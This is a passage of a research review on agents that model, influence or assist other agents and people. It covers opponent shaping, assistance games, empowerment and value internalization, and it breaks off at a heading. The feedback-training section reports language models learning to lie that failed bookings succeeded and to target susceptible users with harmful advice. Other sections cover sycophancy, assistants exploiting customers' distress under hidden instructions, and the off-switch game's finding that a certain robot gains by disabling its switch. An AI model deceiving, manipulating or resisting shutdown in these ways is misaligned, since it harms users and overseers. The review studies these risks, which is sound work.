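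*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that shaping can also work on language models, in both exploitative and cooperative games, though the experiments used only one small model, which chose from a fixed set of moves.

### Partners with a changing strategy

LOLA assumes that the other player learns by a known rule, which is rarely true of people. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had an agent learn from experience how its partner changes. Their method, LILI, represents the partner's strategy in encounter $i$ as a short list of numbers, $z^i$. An encoder predicts these numbers from the previous encounter. It trains partly on how well they help another network reconstruct what happens next, and partly on the agent's reward. The policy trains to maximise reward over a whole series of encounters:

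$$\max_\theta\ \sum_i \gamma^i\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t,z^i)\Big]$$

The agent's actions in one encounter affect the partner's strategy in the next, so influencing the partner can raise the agent's total reward even though this objective has no bonus for influence.

In one simulation, the agent has to get close to a hidden target on a circle. The target moves one step clockwise if the agent finishes an encounter inside the circle, and one step anticlockwise if it finishes outside. A version of LILI trained only on the reward from the current encounter followed the target accurately. The full version deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point.

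Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the other arm had last blocked. LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots, compared with 44% for an agent that did not model the striker's strategy. LILI also earned a bonus for blocks on the left, and it drew 41% of shots to that side, while a version not trained to influence the striker drew about a third.

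The test with a person involved only one expert and left out the full version, which was too brittle to play people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle. The expert took 40 shots against each of the other two agents. The version without influence blocked 29, and the agent with no strategy model blocked 18. The test therefore shows that the model could predict a person's changing strategy, but not that the agent could influence that strategy.

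### Steering people in Overcooked

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) describes agents that steered people. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on recordings, so it doesn't have to experiment on anyone. The researchers recorded 20 ordinary Overcooked games between people, and five in which one player had an extra task that the other didn't know about. They then changed the scoring so that a soup counted double in one kitchen if the agent's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. People playing for the ordinary score have no reason to do either.

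Ten people played with the trained agents. In the delivery kitchen, the agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup. None of the recorded players had used this trick, but some had put down a plate they had picked up by mistake. Hong and colleagues attribute the trick to the agent combining moves like this one from different games.

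In a second experiment, tomato soups counted double and the agent had an explicit model of its partner. An encoder, trained by predicting the next state of the kitchen, summarised the partner's strategy from recent play. The agent blocked the way to the onions until its partner headed for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

Teams scored more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence of influence. Part of this rise may occur because no soup is ready at the start. A better test paired the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. All the agents scored about the same with it, so this agent's advantage with real people probably came from changing what those people did.

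The agent's reward was the new score, under which tomato soup was worth more than onion soup. Blocking the onions therefore helped a partner who wanted points, but the agent would also have blocked someone who simply liked making onion soup. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", since an agent that knows more than a person can coach them, while one with the wrong objective can make them worse off.

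### Negotiating in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before all moving at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, and wrote messages to support its own plans. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

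Cicero modelled people's intentions to improve its own results. An ally can benefit from this for many turns, because a joint attack helps both players. But the players compete for the same territory, so an ally's success is useful to Cicero only while it improves Cicero's own prospects. Cicero could score highly through reliable alliances or well-timed betrayals, so its score doesn't measure how well its allies did.

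### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers of chat assistants can use people's ratings as a reward. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what this teaches a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to reply more like the first group and less like the second.

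When all the simulated users gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

The researchers then made only some users susceptible. In therapy-style conversations, these users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged harmful habits such as gambling or drug use, while the others rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

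Training can reward a model for harmful advice if the model can tell which users are susceptible to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouraging a harmful habit raises their ratings by 4 points but lowers everyone else's by 4. If the model can't tell who is susceptible, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 4 − 0.98 × 4 = −3.84, so training discourages it. If the model can identify the susceptible users, encouraging only them raises the average by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, so training reinforces it.

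In the main experiment, users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or independent, which made the task easier. Williams and colleagues therefore tried other cues on an even mix of susceptible and ordinary users. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to tell users apart from the conversation alone, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. Evidently the model needs only some cue that predicts a good rating and can target users without a concept of vulnerability.

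Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language did not pick up the change in the model trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and more often steered users away from booking.

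When the researchers asked the trained model to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model chooses its reply, but these examples show that a model's stated concern for a user is poor evidence that it is acting in the user's interest.

The study used simulated users with weaknesses the researchers had designed, so the results don't show how often such targeting happens in practice. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater or automated grader that scores it, which makes it harder to exploit an individual's weaknesses.

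### Evidence from deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to this behaviour, along with other changes. The small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. The episode supports the concern that ratings can reward harmful agreement, but the update changed the model's behaviour in general rather than targeting particular users.

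Ratings can still be useful as one reward among several. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model that predicts how often users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Its predictions correlated closely with real reactions over ten updates (r = 0.95). The study recommends combining this score with checks on factual accuracy and safety, because the score mainly captures positive tone.

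Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested whether assistants use what customers reveal about themselves. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then gave it a hidden instruction to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer who said money was very tight asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. One model always recommended the refund until it received the instruction, and then suggested the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

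Of 15 models, 14 followed such instructions, while GPT-6.1-sol promoted the hidden option in at most 2.1% of replies. Twelve models used a customer's distress or lack of money to support the promoted option. In nine openly available models, mentioning money trouble instead of financial comfort raised the rate of this pressure by 10.4 percentage points, after adjustment for differences that existed without the instruction. Distress raised it by 6.7 points. Admitting a lack of knowledge lowered it by 3.4 points, so the models did not exploit every weakness.

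This study shows many assistants using a person's circumstances for somebody else's benefit. Because the goal came from an instruction, the study doesn't test whether training on ratings produces manipulation. The customers were simulated, but Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people took advice from GPT-4o with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the adviser as helpful.

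### Changeable preferences

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model exploited the way users gave ratings. An agent may also be able to change what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this with a modified Markov decision process. The person's reward function, $R_\theta$, depends on a state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the agent's actions can change $\theta$. If the person judges each moment by the preferences they have at the time, the agent's score is

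$$U=\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the agent shows him scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further one at 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If leaving him alone scores 0, an agent that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. The agent's model of Bob is accurate and he ends up satisfied, but he would have objected at the start.

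Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective much like this one. They also consider alternatives, which differ in which of Bob's preferences count:

| Preferences used to judge the outcome | What the best policy does with Bob |
|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him, even with a single step |
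| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| All those he might come to have, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone |

The paper compares eight objectives. All of them can either encourage unwanted influence or be so cautious that the agent often does nothing.

Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that looks only one step ahead won't convert Bob, but it may show people clickbait, which gets their attention now and loses their trust later. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but planning further ahead also gives an agent more reason to change the preferences of someone like Bob.

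Giving weight to a partner's satisfaction doesn't remove an agent's incentive to influence the partner. If the agent's objective depends on whatever the partner currently wants, the agent can gain by changing what the partner wants. Using a fixed copy of the partner's original preferences would avoid this here, but the agent would then ignore any change of mind the partner reached independently.

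### Influence that people want

The numbers in Bob's example could also describe welcome influence. Suppose a child hates the first piano lesson (−100) but enjoys each later one (100). Many people would want the teacher to persist. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story behind their example can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics, so we can't tell from the formal model which influence is legitimate.

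Teaching requires influence. A good teacher predicts how a pupil will change and chooses each lesson partly for its effect on the next, as LILI does with its moves. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use educational assistants and therapy chatbots. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn what each individual wants, but warns that knowing someone's values and emotional vulnerabilities also makes that person easier to manipulate.

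Whether influence helps or harms the partner depends largely on the agent's reward, as with the opponent models trained to win games. An accurate model does not by itself prevent harm. Shaping improved the opponent's result in the prisoner's dilemma but lowered its score in matching pennies.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting influence directly, by capping how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences compared with how they would have developed under some baseline policy. Such a cap could protect Bob, but it could also slow the child's progress, and somebody has to choose the baseline. The strictest rule in the table allows influence only if every possible version of the person finds it at least as good as inaction. That rule also protects Bob, but it would rule out the piano lessons, because the child who hates them would rather have none.

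## Agents rewarded for another agent's success

An agent that steers a person to raise its own reward can do harm even when its model of the person is accurate. One remedy is to reward the agent only when the other agent does well. This is difficult in practice because the agent usually can't observe what the other agent wants.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game for a person and a robot that researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state $s$, their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and a parameter $\theta$ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching the person act. The best pair of policies maximises

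$$J(\pi^H,\pi^R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely and assumes that the person will make two of whichever item they value more. If the person makes two staples, the robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the robot makes staples.

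The person can do better by taking the robot's reasoning into account. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so someone working alone would make the staples. But the robot would then make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the person should do this whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The shared reward therefore gives people a reason to teach the robot, even though the game doesn't reward teaching directly.

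The robot still infers $\theta$ as a means of raising its score, but that score is the person's reward. The Overcooked agent trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play also had partners who liked tomato soup, but its score was the game's points. A robot in an assistance game would make tomato soup if the person valued it more, even if onion soup earned more points.

In the assistance game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is. The robot does not copy the person's desires. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" A robot that adopted a coffee drinker's reward function would try to get coffee for itself.

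### A building assistant in Minecraft

Solving an assistance game exactly is hard because the robot has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Early experiments used small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, used a version of the video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block either of them places or removes, and lose 1 for each mistake.

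PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed at this task. A simulated person needed 200 actions to build the house alone and 203 with the first PPO assistant, which contributed nothing to it. Most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so this one learned to place hardly any.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. This gives a clearer signal, but the assistant still built only 3.5% of the house. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks.

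AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. Its network reads the history of the game, $h$, and predicts both the blueprint and the person's next action. These two predictions have their own loss terms:

$$-\lambda_1\log\hat p(\theta\mid h)\;-\;\lambda_2\log\hat p(a^H\mid h)$$

A search procedure uses the predictions to work out how the game might continue after each possible move and favours moves that lead to a high shared reward. Another part of the network learns to imitate the search's choices. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions to 158.

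The network learns to predict the blueprint much as ToMnet learns to predict which objects an agent will consume, and its prediction loss does not depend on whether the assistant helps. The assistant helps because the search looks for moves that earn the shared reward.

The assistant also needs a realistic partner to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. A behavioural clone predicted their moves well but completed only 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. Simulated builders trained only on reward finished almost the whole house in that time, but their moves were quite unlike people's. A clone combined with planning completed 75% and predicted people's moves nearly as well as the plain clone, so the researchers trained the final assistant with this combined model.

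In the human study, each participant built the same house alone and with three different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a network trained to imitate an expert's assistance and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would remove other blocks with the same mistake.

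The training depended on blueprints, which let the computer score every block, but most things people want from an assistant have no blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose hiding a written description of the task from the assistant and having another model judge whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained on users' ratings can earn reward by fooling the user. Under this proposal it would earn no reward that way, but it might still gain by fooling the judge.

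*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which a person and an assistant play together, but only the person can see the relevant facts. The paper's algorithms eventually earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best joint policy would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable.

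### Keeping another agent's options open

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid inferring goals altogether. Most goals are easier to reach for an agent that can get to many different states, so they reward a helper for the choice available to another agent, the leader:

$$\pi_A^*=\arg\max_{\pi_A}\sum_t\gamma^t\,C_L(s_t)$$

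The simplest version of $C_L$ counts the states the leader can reach within $n$ steps. Another uses the entropy of the leader's state $n$ steps ahead, which also takes into account how likely each state is:

$$C_L(s_t)=-\sum_s P(S_{t+n}=s\mid s_t)\,\log P(S_{t+n}=s\mid s_t)$$

A leader that is equally likely to end up on any of eight squares has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08, while one stuck on a single square has an entropy of 0.

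In the door experiment, the leader's goal is to reach an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The researchers trained the leader first, then kept its policy fixed. When the helper had a long enough horizon and gave enough weight to later rewards, it went to the switch and stayed there. With a short horizon and little weight on later rewards, it did nothing useful.

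Another layout put the apple at the end of a dead-end corridor with the door always open, so the leader needed no help. Helpers with a short horizon and a high weight on later rewards blocked the corridor, because a leader inside it has few places to go. This preserved the leader's options but kept it from the apple, its only goal. A longer horizon prevented the blocking. A helper rewarded directly when the leader got the apple always let it succeed.

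*AvE* (2020), an earlier method that helped people land a simulated spacecraft by making it easier to control, was less reliable in these grids. It opened the door only at a horizon of 3, where it also blocked the corridor.

Franzmeyer and colleagues then tried two larger games. In a foraging game, two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader did about as well with a helper trained on the choice reward as with one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers shielded the leader from its pursuers, and the leader was caught less often than when the helpers shared its reward. The researchers suggest this happened because the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader, while the choice reward changed at every step. The choice reward may therefore be easier to learn from without better describing what the leader wants.

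In both larger games, the researchers used the entropy of the leader's next action as a shortcut for measuring how much choice it had. A leader that heads straight for its apple therefore counts as having no choice, and one that can't decide counts as having a lot. They also computed the reward from the leader's actual policy, which nobody would have for a real person.

### Empowering a person

A person can end up in many different places without having any control over which. Empowerment measures the control. It is the mutual information between a person's action $a^H$ and a later state $s^+$, or how much knowing the action tells you about the state:

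$$I(a^H;\,s^+\mid s)$$

If a cook chooses with equal probability among four moves that lead to four different stations, the cook has 2 bits of empowerment. If a robot pushes the cook to one of those stations at random, whatever the cook does, the entropy of the cook's position is still 2 bits, but the cook's empowerment is zero.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trained Overcooked assistants to raise the empowerment of a behavioural clone. In Cramped Room, the pair scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 when the assistant moved at random and 39.2 when it tried to infer the clone's reward. The experiments did not include real people. The paper also proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a certain average reward. But the average covers goals spread evenly over every possible state, so the proof guarantees little to a person with a particular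 goal.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of empowerment to assistants that suggest code. Predictable code gives the programmer little influence over what comes next, so the assistant should write it and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. The researchers took the longest continuation from human-written programs to which a language model still assigned a high enough probability, and trained the assistant to reproduce it. Empowerment therefore determines only where each training example ends.

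In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted.

### A fixed weight on other agents' rewards

Inference is unnecessary if the agent can see how many points the others receive. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a social value orientation, expressed as a target angle $\alpha^*$. The actual angle depends on the agent's own reward $r_i$ and the others' average reward $\bar r_{-i}$:

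$$U_i=r_i-\lambda\,\lvert\alpha^*-\alpha_i\rvert,\qquad \alpha_i=\arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}$$

A target of 0° corresponds to the agent getting all the reward, 45° to equal shares, and 90° to the others getting everything. This differs from adding the partner's reward, multiplied by a weight *w*, to the agent's own, because an agent with a target of 45° can reduce its penalty by lowering its own reward to match the others' without increasing theirs.

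The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games. In HarvestPatch, apples stop growing back if the players pick a patch bare. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. These are the groups' average total rewards:

| Target angle | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for every agent | 588 | −10 |
| 45° for every agent | 666 | 1 |
| 90° for every agent | 1,553 | 564 |
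| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

Wanting equal shares made little difference in either game. The groups where every agent had a 90° target did much better, but a few agents received most of the reward. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* seems to address this weakness by combining concern for others with a preference for fairness.

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested such agents with people. The coin game had the same rules as the one LOLA agents played, in which a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. Agents with a target of 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone, while those with a target of 0° did not. The researchers also made some agents clumsy by replacing half of their actions with random ones.

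In the first of three studies, 101 people played with all four kinds of agent. They rated the 45° agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and preferred even the clumsy 45° agents to selfish agents that played well. A later study let people choose whether to play another round with the same agent or play alone. Their impressions of the agent's warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their score did.

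### Confident mistakes about people

An assistant that infers goals depends on a model of how people choose, and a wrong model can make it confidently unhelpful. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes. Shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes the person acts as if working alone.

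If the person places a block at the side, this robot reasons that someone building A would certainly do so, while someone building B would do so half the time. Suppose it began with a probability of 0.25 for A. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.25\times1}{0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5}=0.4$$

The robot still favours B and finishes it by putting a block on top. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have finished B by adding one at the side. When the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, nothing the person can do on that turn will get them shape A.

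Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot treat the person's move as a signal. Someone who wanted B could have shown it by building upwards, so a block placed at the side suggests A. They prove that, in a certain class of games, this reasoning lets the robot identify the goal in a single step.

Earlier critics pointed out that such a robot may go wrong if people don't choose their moves as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This is a good argument for the block game, where the other robot can end up building B whichever move the person makes. But a person who places blocks without thinking about the more responsive robot could still mislead it.

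### When the robot is certain

Uncertainty about what the person wants also gives a robot a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting is worth $U$ to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. If the person allows the action with probability $\pi^H(U)$, the robot's gain from waiting is

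$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10:

| Robot's belief | Person decides correctly | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of −10 | Always | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 70% chance of 10, 30% chance of −10 | 90% of the time | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Certain of 10 | Always | 10 | 10 | 0 |
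| Certain of 10 | 90% of the time | 10 | 9 | −1 |

A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch. Its only aim in doing so is to maximise the person's reward.

Sometimes a robot is right not to defer to a human. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer its passenger an off switch. Not deferring is dangerous when the robot's certainty is unfounded. The paper recommends giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty, but a robot that keeps learning tends to become more certain. If its list of possible goals leaves out what the person wants, the evidence may make it certain of a wrong goal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human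 error, so designers can at least calculate when a given robot would stop deferring.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot is uncertain about which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. If some values can't be compared on a single scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the robot is trying to estimate something that does not exist. Rewarding an assistant for a person's choice or empowerment doesn't require the person to have a utility function.

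### Options a person does not want

Empowerment has the opposite weakness, because people often want things that limit their options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that only tried to keep their options open might discourage them from having the child.

The paper's version of empowerment reduces the problem by counting only the influence people have through what they tend to do, rather than everything they could do. This may stop an assistant from protecting options that nobody uses, but it doesn't help the couple if they have always travelled a lot. A longer horizon, which solved the problem of the blocked corridor, might not help them either.

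Helping one person can also take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put an assistant, its user and a bystander in small grids with movable boxes. They trained assistants either to infer and serve the user's goal or to raise the user's empowerment. In 27% to 96% of grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly.

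The highest figure came from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The lowest figure came from assistants that could also freeze the bystander but maximised the user's empowerment, probably because they already modelled the bystander as moving at random.

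Yang and colleagues also rewarded the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell, and the researchers point out that no way of weighting the two people is objectively correct.

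### The designer's choice

In all of these designs, the reward includes the other agent's success before the learning agent has learned anything about its partner. Value uptake is a change in an agent's objective, so an agent that helps because its designers rewarded helping from the start does not demonstrate value uptake. The trained network's own objective may still differ from the reward.

The coin game gives some evidence about whether concern develops without such a reward. The selfish and prosocial agents had the same kind of network, including a component that learns to predict future observations, and both trained for 50 million steps. The only difference in training was the target angle. The selfish agents became good at collecting coins but never learned to leave the other player's coins alone, although that player lost 2 points for each one they took. McKee, Bai and Fiske did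 not check how well either kind of agent modelled the other player, so this does not rule out concern developing from a better model.

A designer could also reward an agent for another's failure. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that changing the sign of its reward would produce an agent that minimises a person's empowerment, and warns that someone could use it against political opponents.

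## Whether an agent can come to hold the values it models

Designers can include a partner's success in an agent's reward, but it is harder to tell whether an agent that only models its partner's goals ever comes to hold them. In a shared-reward game, an agent that holds those goals behaves the same way as one that only models them. The agent's best policy is the same for any weight *w* above −1 that it gives its partner's reward, so training does not push *w* in either direction. An agent could acquire some concern for its partner by accident and keep it, but its behaviour would not show this until the game changed.

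### Changing what the help is worth

Suppose an agent decides which soup to make, and its partner gets 10 from tomato soup and 4 from onion soup. Researchers can leave the partner's payoffs alone and change the agent's:

| Kitchen | Agent's own reward for tomato soup | Agent's own reward for onion soup | Agent prefers tomato soup if *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 10 | 4 | Above −1 |
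| No reward for either soup | 0 | 0 | Above 0 |
| Tomato soup costs the agent 3 points | 7 | 10 | Above 0.5 |
| Reversed payoffs | 4 | 10 | Above 1 |

In the third kitchen, for example, tomato soup is worth 7 + 10*w* to the agent and onion soup is worth 10 + 4*w*. An agent with *w* = 0.3 makes onion soup, so failing this test doesn't prove indifference, and neither did blocking in the earlier kitchen. The test in the kitchen with no reward can detect any positive weight, but an agent with *w* = 0 has no reason to prefer either soup there and may keep making tomato soup out of habit.

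Habit is a problem for all these tests, because a trained network doesn't change when the payoffs do. Further training would gradually remove the habit, but also any real concern. An agent with *w* = 2 that makes tomato soup in the reversed kitchen earns 4 instead of 10, so training will push it towards onions like any other agent. Help that survives long retraining is therefore good evidence of value uptake, while help that disappears could have had either cause. A quicker check is to keep the weights fixed and block the usual way of helping. An agent with a goal may find another way to reach it, but one acting from habit probably won't.

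Researchers could also alter the agent's partner model, changing "prefers tomato" to "prefers onion" in its hidden state. The agent's own reward would have to be independent of what the partner does, because otherwise a purely selfish agent would change its choice too, as a poker player bets differently after revising a model of an opponent. An agent that models its partner only instrumentally should predict different moves from the partner but make the same soup as before. An agent whose objective refers to its model of the partner's wishes should switch to onion soup. An agent that has internalised "make tomato soup" would keep making it. To tell this agent from the instrumental one, the researchers would need one of the kitchens where making tomato soup lowers the agent's reward.

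### A caregiver who leaves

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) ran a version of the test that removes the reward. Their learner moves around a 5-by-5 grid with three obstacles. It loses 0.045 in reward for each step forward and receives 0.4 from a caregiver whenever it reaches a green square. The caregiver's reward stands for social approval, such as praise or a smile.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to go to the green square, but soon stopped reaching it after the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes. A four-step trip had brought a reward of 0.4 from the caregiver and a penalty of 0.18, for a net reward of 0.22. Without the caregiver, only the penalty remained, so the agent did better by turning on the spot, which carried no penalty.

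A second agent also learned to predict the caregiver's reward. Its utility was

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

Here $R_e$ is the reward from the environment (a penalty for moving), $R_s$ is the caregiver's reward, and $P$ is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. $R_i$ is a network's prediction of the reward the caregiver would give for a given state and action. The network trained on rewards the agent stored while the caregiver was present, and each doubling of this data cut its error about tenfold. After the caregiver left, this agent performed as well as one whose caregiver had stayed.

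The reward model also helped the agent learn in harder grids. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents in grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five. An agent that kept learning from its own predicted rewards did significantly better than one with fixed weights. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of an agent that still received the real rewards, although with ten training runs a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reward model may carry over to a new grid when the policy does not, because it only has to evaluate one action at a time, while the policy has to get a whole sequence of moves right.

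In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder always blocked that player's path, and only the agent could move it. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the ordinary agent stopped helping, but the agent with a reward model kept clearing the path in new grids.

The reward model has to be accurate. With a twelfth of the data, the agent reached the green square less and less often after the caregiver left, even though its predicted reward rose. It was repeating loops that its faulty model scored highly but that never reached the square.

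The successful agent shows value uptake by the definition used here. The caregiver's preference became part of its objective and guided its behaviour even when acting on that preference took effort and brought the agent no separate benefit. But the researchers had written the term $(1-P)R_i$ into its utility. Without that term, the same network could have learned the same predictions about what would please the caregiver, and the agent would still have given up the task. The experiment shows what an agent does once its model of someone's wishes feeds into its reward, but it doesn't test whether such a link would form by itself.

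The link also lasts only because the reward model stops learning when the caregiver leaves. If the agent had kept training the model and recorded each unrewarded visit as a zero, the predictions would have fallen to zero and the behaviour would have faded.

In the boulder game, the agent internalised the caregiver's wish that the other player reach the green square, not the player's own wish to get there. If the player began to want a different square, the agent's reward model would probably give it no reason to help. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner raise the related difficulty that a real caregiver would probably praise the agent for moving the boulder, and an agent like theirs would then learn that moving boulders is the goal.

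### Making the self and the other look alike

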